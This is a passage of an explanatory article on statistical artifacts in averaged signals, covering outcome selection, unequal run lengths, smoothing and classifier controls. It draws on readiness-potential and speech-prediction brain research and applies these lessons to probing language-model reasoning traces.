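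Du and colleagues also examined single runs and found jumps in many of them. They called a climb sudden if one step made up at least half of it. In wrong solutions written without the models' thinking mode, 48% to 56% climbed suddenly and 39% to 46% gradually. With thinking mode on, which they tested only in the smallest model, 24% climbed suddenly and 59% gradually. A climb made of three equal jumps does not count as sudden on this definition, so "gradual" need not mean a smooth ramp. To find the steps that mattered, they divided each run into level stretches separated by jumps, a method that can mistake a ramp for a jump. When they simulated ramps spread over five steps, the method attributed the change to a single step 81% of the time. To estimate how often this mistake might occur in real runs, they searched separately, with a more sensitive setting, for the staircase of small changes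 that a real ramp would leave. They found one in only 4% to 13% of runs.

Probe scores and forced answers are rarely calibrated, so E[p²]/p₀ does not apply to them exactly. For any score x, calibrated or not, the selected average exceeds the average over all runs by

Cov(x, Y)/p₀,

where Y is 1 for runs that end in the outcome and 0 for the rest, and Cov is their covariance (own arithmetic). As the score becomes more closely related to the outcome, this gap grows. A selected climb can thus be good evidence that information about the outcome builds up across the runs as a group. Whether it builds up gradually within one run is a separate matter.

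A researcher can test whether a forecast's changes are unpredictable. *Martingale Score* (2025) regresses each change in belief on the belief before it, which should give a slope of zero if the changes are unpredictable. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test to language model agents, and also uses Augenblick and Rabin's comparison of squared changes with the reduction in uncertainty. If the forecast drifts, the average over all runs may climb too, and selection explains only the extra climb in the selected runs.

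### Runs of different lengths

Traces that never change can also produce a rising average. Suppose half of the runs last 100 tokens with a constant score of 0.8, and half last 300 tokens with a constant score of 0.3. At lag 200, only the long runs have a value, so the average is 0.3. At lag 50, both groups contribute and the average is 0.55. The average rises only at lag 100, where the short runs enter it.

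With many different lengths, the step becomes a ramp. Suppose run lengths are spread evenly between 100 and 300 tokens, and each run has a constant score, which falls linearly with length from 0.8 for the shortest runs to 0.3 for the longest. The average is then 0.30 at lag 300, 0.43 at lag 200 and 0.55 at lag 100, and stays level after that (own arithmetic). Scores could easily fall with length like this if harder questions make a model less confident and also make it produce longer runs.

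Aligning the runs to the prompt reverses the effect. In the two-group example, the average is 0.55 for the first 100 tokens and then drops to 0.3, because the short runs have ended. A researcher who saw the prompt-locked average fall and the response-locked average rise might think a signal builds up before the output, even though every individual trace is flat.

Economists have the same difficulty when they align records to the date a policy took effect. *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (2024) explains that when all records cover the same calendar period but the policy begins at different dates, they cover different lengths of time before and after it. It recommends plotting separate curves for groups that started at the same date, or averaging only units with data throughout the window. *Using did_multiplegt_dyn to Estimate Event-Study Effects in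 Complex Designs* (2025) describes a software option for restricting the average in this way. In medical research, *Backward estimation of stochastic processes with failure events as time origins* (2010) follows patients' costs backwards from an end event, and defines the average only for patients who lasted at least as long as the window.

The equivalent for language models is to fix a window and use the same runs at every lag. In the first example, a window of 300 tokens gives a flat line at 0.3, and a window of 100 tokens gives a flat line at 0.55. The longer window leaves out every short run, so its result may not hold for them. Plotting short and long runs separately keeps the short runs, and here the curves would be flat at 0.8 for short runs and 0.3 for long ones.

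### Progress as a fraction, and smoothing

Some researchers avoid unequal lengths by plotting the score against the fraction of the run completed, so every run covers the whole axis. This is standard in mouse tracking, where psychologists record the path of a cursor as a person moves it towards one of two answers. *Unraveling the neural basis of repeated moral decisions*, for example, divides every trial into 101 equal time bins before averaging.

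But stretching runs to a common length misaligns events that were aligned by token count. Suppose a score jumps from 0 to 1 20 tokens before the output in every run, and run lengths are spread evenly from 40 to 400 tokens. The jump then comes halfway through the shortest run and 95% of the way through the longest.

| Fraction of the run completed (own arithmetic) | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
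| Average score | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The same runs give a clean step at lag 20 when plotted in tokens before the output, but seem to speed up over the second half of the reasoning when plotted by fraction. Plotting by fraction would also spread out an event at a fixed distance from the prompt.

Wide bins blur the curve further. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) divides each reasoning trace into ten bins and compares traces with right and wrong answers, so it combines this blurring with selection by outcome. In a 5,000-token trace, each bin would average 500 tokens, and a jump inside a bin would appear as an intermediate value.

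Stretching also doesn't solve the problem of averaging different kinds of runs together. In mouse tracking, a few trials with abrupt changes of direction can distort the average path, so *Lost to translation* advises researchers to report how often such trials occur.

Smoothing can make a change seem to begin before it does. A moving average replaces each value with the mean of the values around it, and if the window is centred, half of those neighbours come later. For example, if a score is 0 until the output and 1 from the output onwards, a centred window of 21 tokens gives a smoothed score of 0.05 at lag 10, 0.29 at lag 5 and 0.48 at lag 1 (own arithmetic). A trailing window, which uses only the current and earlier tokens, also turns the jump into a ramp, but that ramp begins at the jump.

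*Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* gives a real example from 20 learners, in which a moving window that ran across the breaks between training sessions produced a smooth S-shaped curve and hid the effects of the breaks. The end of the prompt and the start of the final answer are similar boundaries in a language model's run, and a window that crosses either one mixes activity from before and after it.

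The table lists each cause with a check. More than one cause can be at work in the same plot.

| Cause | Averaged curve | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Each run jumps at a different lag | A ramp whose shape follows the spread of the delays | Plot a histogram at a middle lag and look for two clusters |
| Selection by outcome | A climb towards the outcome, even when aligned to the prompt | Average the score for one fixed outcome over all runs |
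| Unequal run lengths | A rise or fall at the lags where runs enter the average | Use the same runs at every lag, or draw separate curves by length |
| Plotting by fraction completed | A sharp event spread over much of the run | Replot in tokens, once from the prompt and once from the output |
| Centred smoothing | A rise that starts up to half a window too early | Plot the unsmoothed values or use a trailing window |

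## What did brain research find when it tested the noise explanation?

The best-studied averaged ramp is the readiness potential, which Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered in 1965. They recorded the electrical potential at the scalp while people made self-paced movements, pausing about 15 to 25 seconds between them. When they lined up the recordings by the time of movement and averaged them, the potential slowly became more negative before the movement, often starting a second or more ahead. For more than forty years, most researchers thought this ramp reflected planning and preparation for the movement.

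### Libet's reading and an early objection

In 1983, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues compared when the readiness potential began with when people felt the urge to move. Participants watched a fast clock and flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they liked. After each movement, they reported where the clock had stood when they first felt the urge. On average, the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. The averaged potential began to climb about 500 milliseconds before spontaneous movements, and about 1,000 milliseconds before movements that people had planned to some extent.

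Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain usually starts a voluntary act unconsciously, and many readers took this as evidence against free will. In their 2021 review, Schurger and colleagues point out that the argument holds only if the climb comes after the decision, reflects a real process leading to the movement, and begins at a significant moment in that process. The averaged curve cannot establish any of these conditions.

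The neurophysiologist John Eccles offered another explanation in a 1985 commentary called *Mental summation*. Bogler and colleagues count it among several accounts from that year that explained Libet's results by slow fluctuations in brain activity. Some of these accounts were dualist, meaning they treated the mind as separate from the brain. The 2021 review describes a newer proposal that doesn't need dualism. Under this proposal, the motor system is slightly more excitable while the slow scalp potential is negative, so spontaneous movements are more likely then. This works like the soft threshold in the sampling example above.

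### The leaky stochastic accumulator

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, turned the idea into a model they could fit to data. They repeated Libet's task with 16 people, who waited for the clock to complete one three-second turn and then pressed a button whenever they chose. Two showed no readiness potential, leaving 14 for the analysis of brain activity.

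In the model, activity x builds up from zero in each trial according to

dx = (I − kx)dt + c·dW,

and a movement follows when x first reaches a threshold. I is a constant input, k is the leak, and c·dW is Gaussian noise. In a simulation with time steps of length Δt, the noise at each step is c√Δt times a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constant input represents the pressure to move at some point, since the experimenter expects one movement per trial.

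Schurger and colleagues set c to 0.1 and Δt to 0.001 seconds. They divided each person's waiting times by that person's mean, then chose I, k and the threshold so that the simulated waiting times matched the real ones. The best fit had I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298.

With these values and no noise, x would rise to I/k = 0.22 and stay there, so no movement would happen. With noise, x fluctuates around 0.22 with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1, and the threshold is about 0.8 standard deviations above that level. Once x has settled, two values one second apart have a correlation of 0.61 (own arithmetic). x is therefore the autoregressive noise from earlier with a constant input added.

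The team kept these values and averaged 1,000 simulated trials backwards from the crossing. They compared the result with the recorded potential from 3 to 0.15 seconds before the button press. They left out the last 150 milliseconds because the brain is probably already executing the movement by then. The fit was close (r² = 0.96), and nearby parameter values fitted less well.

Parameters chosen from behaviour also matched the shape of a brain signal, which counts in the model's favour. But two smooth rising curves tend to correlate strongly anyway. Over three seconds, a straight line and an exponential curve with a time constant of one second share 88% of their variance (own arithmetic). An r² of 0.96 therefore does not rule out other models.

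### Unpredictable clicks

If the fluctuations go on all the time, they should also occur when no movement is coming. To test this, Schurger and colleagues ran another 150 trials per person, in which a click could sound at a random moment and participants had to press the button as fast as possible when they heard it. Someone whose activity happened to be close to the threshold should respond sooner, so a more negative potential should precede the fastest responses, even though nobody could anticipate the click.

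The researchers compared the fastest third of responses with the slowest third in 13 people. During the half second before the click, the potential was more negative in trials with fast responses than in trials with slow ones (p < 0.005). Simulated trials showed the same pattern when a steep ramp was added at the click to represent the forced response.

The researchers had asked participants to say "coincidence" if they were already about to move when the click sounded, and left out those trials, about 4% of the total. Fast and slow responses came equally often at all times in the trial, which would not be expected if readiness had grown over the course of each trial and made late responses both faster and more negative.

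The click test is close to a matched control, because the timing of the click did not depend on the brain activity before it. It is good evidence that slow fluctuations occur when no movement is imminent and that they are related to how quickly people respond. It is weaker evidence that the same fluctuations trigger spontaneous movements, since changes in general alertness might affect both the potential and the response time. Schurger and colleagues write that the readiness potential *could* reflect spontaneous activity, but that their study does not prove it does.

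### Noise that is already autocorrelated

The 2012 model adds up white noise, but real brain activity is autocorrelated. Its power falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f^β, where β = 0 is white noise. In 2018, Schurger therefore reanalysed the 2012 recordings using a model with autocorrelated input noise. The best fit had β = 1.4, close to the 1.34 he measured in the recordings. The other fitted values were I = 0.1, k = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.1256.

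The averaged input can also ramp in this model, so the readiness potential might reflect either the input or the accumulated total. These two possibilities lead to opposite predictions about waiting times. A short wait usually means that the input was high throughout, so the averaged input should be higher before short waits than before long ones. High input also makes the total rise steeply to the threshold, so a second before the crossing, the total should be lower in trials with short waits. In the recordings, the early part of the potential was larger before short waits (p < 0.01), which is consistent with the potential reflecting the input.

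Schurger also predicted when people would report the urge to move. He added a warning threshold slightly below the main one and assumed that the reported time depends partly on the delay between the two crossings. After a long wait, the total tends to rise more gradually, so the delay should be longer and the reported urge earlier. Waiting time and reported urge time were correlated in the predicted direction in 13 of 14 people. The correlation was weak, at −0.116 in the pooled data, so waiting time accounted for about 1.3% of the variance in reported times. For each extra second of waiting, the reported urge came about 12 milliseconds earlier (own arithmetic).

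Both predictions were specific and could have failed, which makes them better tests than another fit to the average. But they came from the same 14 people as the original model, so they needed checking in a new group.

### Do trials become more alike before an action?

An average doesn't show how much trials differ from each other. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) used this variability to look for preparation in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*. In their task, 22 people waited for moving dots to drift left or right and earned two pence for reporting the direction correctly. The wait could last up to a minute, but participants could skip it by pressing both keys and earn one penny instead. In other blocks, they skipped only when a cross on the screen turned red. The researchers copied the timing of these cues from each person's earlier skips, so the average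 waits were similar, at 7.3 and 7.6 seconds.

The standard deviation across trials fell before both kinds of skip. Some of this fall is artificial, because the researchers set every trace to zero at the moment of action, which makes the standard deviation zero there too. But it fell further before self-initiated skips, and the difference lasted from about 1.5 to 0.1 seconds before the action. No such difference appeared before responses to the dots, which suggests that a general difference between the blocks did not cause it.

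Khalighinejad and colleagues reproduced this pattern with the accumulator by letting the noise change during a trial. When they fitted the model to each person's average potential, the noise term c fell by 0.03 before self-initiated skips and rose by 0.02 before cued ones. They concluded that a consistent process reduces neural noise before people act on their own initiative.

Some of the difference could arise even if the noise stayed constant. If people act when a fluctuation reaches a fixed level, the traces are all at that level when they act, whereas the traces for cued actions are at different levels. With a leak of 0.5 per second and every trace set to zero at the action, the standard deviation one second earlier would be about 10% lower for actions at a fixed level than for cued ones (own arithmetic). The researchers got similar results with another baseline, but that does not rule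 out this effect, because changing the baseline does not remove it.

Their analysis of single trials is harder to explain this way. They measured the standard deviation within 100-millisecond windows and found that it fell slightly as self-initiated skips approached but rose slightly before cued ones. This may be evidence of preparation. Schurger and colleagues replied in their 2021 review that a change in variability before an event, like a change in the mean, need not reflect intentional preparation. The change in variability also does not show when a movement becomes settled.

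### How much does the noise contribute?

The 2012 paper describes an accumulator "fed solely with internal physiological noise", but its fitted model also has a constant input. Bogler and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials with the published values and added up what each input had supplied by the time the accumulator crossed the threshold. The constant input had supplied 0.7 on average, more than twice the threshold, and the leak had removed the excess. The noise had supplied zero on average, and in many trials its total was negative. They argue that later summaries of the model often mention only the noise and so leave out the larger component.

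The model needs the constant input to match the waiting times in the data, although it can produce an averaged ramp without it. In the simulation, 52.7% of trials crossed the threshold within five seconds, while the average signal was still approaching its final level. Bogler and colleagues therefore reject the common description in which the constant input first lifts activity close to the threshold and noise then carries it across.

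However, the average of zero doesn't measure how important the noise is. Each step's noise has mean zero whatever came before, so the total noise up to the crossing also averages zero, however strong the noise is (own arithmetic). The total is positive in short trials and negative in long ones. Bogler and colleagues agree that all the variation in waiting times comes from the noise.

In the 2012 model, noise also triggers each crossing. Above 0.22, the leak removes more than the constant input adds, so only noise can raise the activity from there to the threshold at 0.298. But with the 2018 values, the constant input alone would raise the activity to the threshold of 0.1256 after 2.3 seconds of model time, and the activity would eventually settle at 0.167 (own arithmetic).

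A more serious objection is that nobody has measured the fluctuations. Researchers infer them from waiting times and an averaged potential. To show that other models fit too, Bogler and colleagues used a linear ballistic accumulator, which draws a starting point and a slope at the beginning of each trial, then follows a straight line to the threshold, without noise along the way. It produced similar waiting times and fit the averaged potential well. It is also consistent with the main result of the click test, because a line closer to the threshold when the click sounds has less distance left to cover.

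The ballistic model can produce a curved ramp even though its single trials are straight lines, because steep trials are short and drop out of the average at longer lags (own arithmetic). This is the effect of unequal run lengths described above. If every trial covered the whole window, the average would be straight. The two models therefore produce similar averages from very different single trials. In the ballistic model, every trial that ends in a movement climbs steadily and its timing is fixed from the start, whereas in the noise model the timing isn't settled until late.

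### Looking for the potential without a movement

The 2012 model implies that similar deflections should often occur without a movement. In one search for them, researchers looked through recordings from a self-initiated movement task for stretches that matched the averaged readiness potential. Schurger and colleagues discuss this search in their 2021 review.

This approach cannot settle the question with scalp recordings. The noise in them is autocorrelated and much stronger than the signal, so it will often match a smooth ramp by chance. These matches may be unrelated to the weaker deflections that make up the readiness potential. When a match occurs without a movement, we cannot tell from the recording whether it is noise or a real readiness potential that failed to trigger a movement.

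Looking for the potential before individual movements runs into the same difficulty. The review describes one attempt that combined signals from many electrodes. The potentials it found came at varying times before the movement and were statistically indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations at rest. Earlier attempts to predict movements in real time did only modestly better than chance. The noise model would lead us to expect weak prediction, because fluctuations often approach the threshold without crossing it. But a real preparatory signal buried in much larger noise would also predict poorly. In 2026, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues instead tested when a classifier can detect an upcoming movement.

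### Asking people whether they were preparing

In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) tested whether the early climb is related to a feeling of preparing to move. They asked 24 people to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they liked. In some trials a tone sounded before they pressed, and they had to hold still and report whether they had already been preparing to move.

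For the 20 people with a visible readiness potential, the researchers compared the quarter second before the tone. They found no difference between trials in which people said they had been preparing and trials in which they said they had not. The Bayes factor was 0.091, which means the data were about eleven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one.

In some other trials, people failed to hold still and pressed the key within 200 milliseconds of the tone. A clear readiness potential preceded these presses. When Gavenas and colleagues added these trials to the ones with reported preparation, the average for the combined group also climbed before the tone. A few movements already under way can therefore produce a ramp in the average of a whole group of trials. Earlier studies that found a link between the potential and awareness may have mixed the two kinds of trial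 in this way.

The team also simulated the task with several models. If the climb began with a decision that people could report immediately, the potential should have differed between the two kinds of report, but it did not. The ballistic accumulator also produced a difference that was absent from the data. The noise accumulator matched the data only when the simulated reports depended on whether activity rose or fell during the 200 milliseconds after the tone. With white noise, that direction is almost independent of earlier activity.

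This is weak support for the noise accumulator. When the researchers assigned the reports at random, every model matched, so the results would look the same if people based their answers on something unrelated to the potential. Libet claimed that the decision begins unconsciously, and an unconscious decision might well not show up in people's reports. The successful version of the noise accumulator also implies that activity should rise after the tone in one group and fall in the other. The recordings did not show this, although the brain's response to the tone may have hidden it.

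Gavenas and colleagues also looked for the relation between waiting time and the size of the potential, which had supported Schurger's 2018 model, and did not find it. This does not refute the earlier result, because their task was different, with an average wait of about four seconds instead of seven in the original version of the 2012 task. But the new result weakens the evidence that the potential reflects the accumulator's input.

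### Drift without commitment

People who call the readiness potential "just noise" may mean that the ramp exists only in the average, as with the sudden jumps described above. Or they may mean that single trials do drift upward before a movement, but that the movement is not yet settled during the drift.

The 2012 model fits the latter view. Every simulated trial rises before it crosses the threshold, partly because of the constant input and partly because of the noise. But until shortly before the crossing, the rise could have faded away. Schurger and colleagues use the word "decision" only for the crossing, which they place about 150 milliseconds before the button press. A steady rise in a single trial would therefore be evidence against the view that the ramp exists only in the average, but it would not refute their model.

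Recordings from inside the brain might show what single trials look like, but so far researchers disagree about them. Bogler and colleagues cite recordings from human neurons as evidence of a slow, gradual build-up before a decision. According to the 2021 review, the build-up in such recordings is clear in the average but not readily visible in single trials. Researchers have had a similar disagreement about neurons in the parietal cortex.

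The evidence from animals is also disputed. Murakami and colleagues (2014) recorded neurons in the motor cortex of rats that were waiting for a large reward and could give up at any time to take a smaller one. Some neurons increased their firing to a fixed level just as the rat gave up, like an accumulator reaching its threshold. The firing of other neurons was related to how long the rat would wait, and Schurger compares these neurons to the accumulator's input. Bogler and colleagues object that most of the information about waiting time appeared around the start of the trial or earlier. That would fit a bias set in advance better than an input that arrives throughout the wait.

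Gavenas and colleagues report that in earlier work they extended the noise accumulator to a network of simulated spiking neurons, and that this model could account for activity before movements, both in single neurons and in the whole network. This makes the noise account more biologically plausible, but a simulation can only show that the mechanism could produce this activity, not that real brains work this way.

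Other evidence bears more directly on when people commit to a movement. The pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord shows no change in excitability until the last 100 milliseconds before the muscle contracts, when it abruptly becomes more excitable. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues estimated in 2016 that people can cancel a self-initiated movement until about 200 milliseconds before it begins. Both findings suggest that something decisive happens long after the averaged potential starts to rise.

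But the ability to cancel a movement does not show that its timing had yet to be set. In the ballistic model, the time of the movement is set at the start of the trial unless something interrupts it, so a person told to stop could still stop much later. To decide between the models, researchers would need to know how likely a given brain state is to lead to a movement when nobody interrupts, and scalp recordings are too noisy to show this in single trials.

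## Can a classifier's accuracy climb early when there is no early signal?

A classifier can combine many electrodes, or thousands of activations, so it may detect a coming event in a single trial where a plotted trace looks like noise. Researchers often train one at each lag and plot its accuracy. Each classifier learns to separate positive examples, which come from just before the event, from negative examples, which the researcher has to choose. A poor choice can make accuracy climb early even when the data contain no early signal. Accuracy that starts to rise a second before a movement therefore may not mean that the brain was already preparing the movement.

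### A slideshow with two kinds of trial

Jeay-Bizot and colleagues compared two such choices on the same EEG recordings. Fifteen people watched a slideshow of nature photographs, for 350 to 1,400 trials each. Before each photograph, a word on the screen indicated whether the trial was manual or automatic. In manual trials, participants looked at the picture for about three seconds or more, then pressed a button to change the slide whenever they liked. In automatic trials, the computer changed the slide after a delay drawn from the participant's own waiting times in manual trials. The waits were therefore similar, but only manual trials ended with a movement.

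The researchers trained a separate classifier on each half-second window of the recording, moving the window in steps of 20 milliseconds. They plotted each result at the end of its window, so no point on the curve used later activity. In the matched comparison, the classifier was trained to distinguish manual trials from automatic ones at the same time relative to the slide change. In the earlier-window comparison, which several older studies had used, it was trained to distinguish each window of the manual trials from a fixed window in the same trials, 3 to 2.5 seconds before the movement.

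The averaged potential over the motor cortex climbed early, as in older experiments. The team dated the start of the climb by three standard methods, and applied the same methods to the AUC in the matched comparison:

| Method | Averaged potential | AUC, matched comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Last crossing of the baseline | −1.13 s | −0.44 s |
| Point after which 90% of the climb's area lies | −0.77 s | −0.34 s |
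| First lasting difference from baseline in a t-test | −0.53 s | −0.10 s |

The AUC reached 0.87 just after the movement. Even the start at −0.44 seconds is probably too early for most participants, because the curve averages 15 people and a few with early decoding made it rise sooner. When the researchers found the point in each trial from which the classifier stayed correct, the median across participants was 85 milliseconds before the button press. The median time at which a participant's own AUC rose clearly above 0.5 and stayed there was 20 milliseconds after the press.

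The earlier-window comparison differed from the matched comparison only in its negative examples, yet successful decoding began earlier. The onset was 0.97 seconds earlier when the team dated it trial by trial, and 1.98 seconds earlier when they dated it from each participant's AUC.

The automatic trials suggest one reason for the gap. The averaged potential also climbed before automatic slide changes, starting 1.01 seconds ahead by the baseline-crossing method and 0.22 seconds ahead by the t-test. No movement was coming, so this climb probably reflects anticipation of the next picture. Anticipation helps the classifier in the earlier-window comparison because there was less of it two seconds before. It helps much less in the matched comparison, because both kinds of trial contain it.

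Jeay-Bizot and colleagues also tried a much simpler classifier, which used only the slope of the signal at each electrode. It did about as well as the main classifier until the slide change. The average clearly showed the slow climb, but in single trials its slope was almost no help in predicting a movement.

### Simulations with noise

The team then ran both comparisons on simulated data, with 1,400 trials in each set. One set came from the leaky accumulator with its published 2012 values, aligned to the threshold crossing. The other was pink noise, whose power is inversely proportional to frequency. For the matched comparison, they randomly labelled half of the trials "automatic". The AUC stayed around 0.5 in both sets, while the earlier-window comparison produced a ramp in both. The accumulator data gave a similar ramp when the negative examples came from before the start of the trial.

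As the preprint acknowledges, accuracy stays flat because the labels are random, and no classifier can separate two samples from the same distribution. Every trial in the accumulator set ends in a threshold crossing, whatever its label, so the simulation doesn't show what a matched comparison would find if noise triggered an output in one group but not the other.

A classifier's accuracy can climb before the output even on the autoregressive noise described earlier. If φ = 0.95, the output occurs at a trace value of 2, and the classifier uses only the trace's value, its AUC is about 0.57 at lag 40, 0.70 at lag 20 and 0.82 at lag 10 (own arithmetic). These figures are nearly the same whether the negatives come from 100 tokens earlier in the same runs or from ordinary stretches that no output follows. So a matched control does not flatten the ramp when fluctuations help to trigger the output,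 and it shouldn't, because a high trace then carries some information about whether the output is coming.

A matched control removes whatever both groups have in common. Suppose every trace rises by one standard deviation over the window, whether or not an output follows. The earlier-window comparison would climb from 0.5 to 0.76, while the matched comparison would stay at 0.5 (own arithmetic).

The ramp in pink noise is harder to explain, because autocorrelation can't produce it unless something also makes one window different from the others. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues attribute the ramp to autocorrelation, since values in a slowly changing signal differ more as the time between them grows. But if the noise is stationary and the trials start at arbitrary moments, an early window has the same distribution as a late one, so a classifier should do no better than chance on new trials, however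 strong the autocorrelation.

Baseline subtraction could make a classifier's accuracy climb early without any early signal. Researchers often subtract the average of an early stretch from each trace, which brings all the traces close to zero there and lets them spread out afterwards. Suppose we subtract the value at one token from autoregressive noise with φ = 0.95, and take the negative examples from five tokens after that baseline. The averaged trace stays flat, but a classifier that uses the distance from zero has an AUC of 0.59 ten tokens after the baseline, 0.66 after twenty and 0.71 after fifty (own arithmetic).

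Jeay-Bizot and colleagues subtracted a baseline of this kind from their real recordings, and their early window came immediately after the baseline. They describe no baseline subtraction for the pink noise, so it may not have produced their curve. Any study that subtracts the start of a window and then uses nearby activity as its negative examples could still have this problem.

### How much the null result can prove

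The case against an early commitment depends on the classifier's failure to find one in the matched comparison. That failure could mean that there was no early signal or that it was too weak to detect. The journal *eLife* published the preprint unrevised with two public reviews, and this was the first reviewer's main objection. The reviewer pointed out that the AUC curve is slightly above 0.5 even before the last 100 milliseconds, and that the averaged potentials in the two conditions seem to separate about half a second before the slide change. With 15 participants, neither observation is good evidence that the early effect is zero.

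A real early effect could well be this small. In the soft-threshold example, a fluctuation that made the output only 10% likelier produced a visible ramp in the average but an AUC of 0.53. For a participant with 350 trials, half of each kind, chance alone would typically move the AUC by about 0.03 in either direction (own arithmetic). An effect of that size would be undetectable in such a participant, and it would show up in the group average only if it were fairly consistent across people.

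Jeay-Bizot and colleagues reply that their classifier did very well around the time of the movement, and also long before it when they used the earlier-window comparison. The reviewer answers that a classifier that detects large differences may still miss small ones. The reviewer also suspects that parts of the signal processing, such as reducing the sampling rate from 2,048 to 500 measurements per second, added noise that could hide subtle effects.

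Another result in the preprint supports the reviewer's caution. While the word "manual" or "automatic" was on the screen, the classifier could distinguish the two kinds of trial, with individual AUCs peaking at about 0.65. Participants presumably remembered the instruction throughout the wait, since they acted on it at the end, but the AUC was close to chance in the seconds before the slide changed. The researchers accept that this knowledge may have been present in a form that EEG does not show. An early decision to move could be hidden in the same way, and the researchers acknowledge this possibility for individual neurons.

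The reviewer's concern about the half-second windows is less serious. A point plotted at −0.1 seconds uses activity from −0.6 to −0.1 seconds, so early activity may have contributed to the classifier's success there. But the window ending at −0.2 seconds contains most of the same activity, and its AUC was near chance, so the early activity was not enough without the last tenth of a second.

The matching was also imperfect. In manual trials, people chose when the slide would change and could expect the feel of the button, while in automatic trials they had only a rough idea of the timing. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues argue that such differences can only make the trials easier to tell apart, so they cannot explain why the classifier failed to do so. This is usually right, but two differences can cancel. If waiting for an unpredictable slide produced about as much slow activity as preparing to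 press, the total could be similar in both conditions. Complete cancellation is unlikely, though, because the classifier used 23 electrodes and the differences between them.

Both reviewers questioned what the comparison measures. The second noted that the conditions differ in whether a movement occurs, so the result concerns movement rather than intention. The first added that early decoding would also have been consistent with a late decision, because an accumulator rises before it reaches its threshold.

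### Other choices of negative examples

At least one comparison between active and passive trials has found an early rise in accuracy. Ody, Straube and He (2023) trained classifiers to tell active from passive movements in EEG. Accuracy began rising about 800 milliseconds before the movement and reached about 85% at the movement. This is evidence that EEG can contain early information even when active trials are compared with passive ones. Whether that information reflects preparation depends on how well the conditions were matched. If people could predict the timing of active movements better than that of passive ones, differences in anticipation could produce part of the rise.

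Random stretches of activity can also serve as the control. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* compared activity before a lever pull with random segments centred at least 3 seconds from any pull, and decoded upcoming pulls several seconds ahead. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues object that segments from recordings that lead up to a movement are not an independent control.

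Another difference is that the positive examples came only from pulls that followed at least 15 seconds without another pull, whereas a random segment, as defined, could fall a few seconds after one. If the after-effects of a pull last that long, the classifier could use them to recognise some of the negatives without detecting any preparation in the positives. Requiring the same quiet period before every segment would rule this out.

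Recordings from individual neurons may show more than EEG does. *A brain-wide, trial- and time-dependent deterministic drive for self-initiated action decisions*, a preprint on mice, reports that activity across eight brain areas predicted the timing of actions up to several seconds ahead. The slideshow result cannot rule this out, because it concerns what a classifier can detect in human scalp EEG. But it does show that an early climb in the averaged EEG is poor evidence that a classifier could detect an early decision in that signal.

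### When later words predict earlier activity

Dependence over time can also mislead when the event comes from outside the system being measured. In 2022, Goldstein and colleagues reported that brain activity in people listening to a story was related to each word up to two seconds before they heard it. They could predict this earlier activity from the coming word's vector, a list of numbers that represents the word, and took this as a sign that the brain was predicting the word.

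Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, repeated the analysis on recordings of the brain's magnetic fields from three people who had each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. The early effect appeared again, and was stronger for words that were easy for a language model to predict. The researchers then replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech. A word's vector also predicted the sound before that word, again more strongly for predictable words.

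The early effect appears even in the sound recording, which involves no prediction, because neighbouring words are related. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so a regression given the later word can partly reconstruct the earlier one, along with its sound and the brain's response to it. In a second dataset, with 27 listeners and computer-generated speech, neither the brain recordings nor the sound showed the advantage for predictable words. This parallel is good evidence that the early effect comes largely from the text.

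The usual corrections did not solve the problem. Schönmann and colleagues removed from each word vector everything a linear model could predict from the previous word's vector. The corrected vectors no longer predicted earlier vectors, but they still predicted the earlier sound. If a vector still identifies its word, the regression can learn what tends to come before that word.

In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) analysed the same Sherlock Holmes recordings and added recordings from electrodes placed in or on the brains of nine patients. They removed the influence of the eight preceding words from each vector. The early effect remained, and they concluded that correlations between neighbouring vectors could not explain it. The test on sound makes that conclusion doubtful, because the effect also survived a similar correction in that test, which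 involved no prediction.

In a more informative test, Azizpour and colleagues trained a model on brain activity about 300 milliseconds after a word began, when the activity's link to the word vector was strongest, and applied it to other moments. If the brain activates a word's representation in advance, this model should also work before the word begins. It worked only shortly before, so advance activation could account for at most about 400 milliseconds of an effect that began up to a second ahead. This overlap disappeared after they removed the correlation between activity before and after the word's onset, but models trained separately at each early moment still worked.

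### Choosing examples for a probe on tokens

These experiments all used brain recordings, so applying their results to language models is an inference. A probe on tokens has the same basic problem. If its positive examples come from just before an output and its negatives from elsewhere in the same runs, the positives come later in the text on average. If the activations encode position in the text, even weakly, the probe can use it to help distinguish positives from negatives.

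Suppose the output is equally likely to fall anywhere from token 100 to token 300. Each negative example is a random token from before the output in a randomly chosen run. The probe reads the token's position and nothing else:

| Lag of the positive examples (own arithmetic) | 100 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC from position alone | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The curve looks like a decision forming over a hundred tokens. Drawing the negatives only from the start of each run would make the problem worse, because position alone could then separate the two sets almost perfectly.

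For a positive example at token 180, a better negative is token 180 of another run that produces no output around that point. The two runs should also have similar prompts and be at a similar stage, because a run that is still analysing the question is a poor match for one that is already writing its conclusion. Researchers can also train a second probe on token position alone and check how much accuracy the activations add beyond that.

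Researchers could also adapt the test on speech sounds by running the same analysis on fixed word vectors of the tokens written so far, which contain the text but none of the model's computation. If the accuracy of a probe trained on these vectors climbs in the same way, the original probe's accuracy may come only from the text the model has already written.

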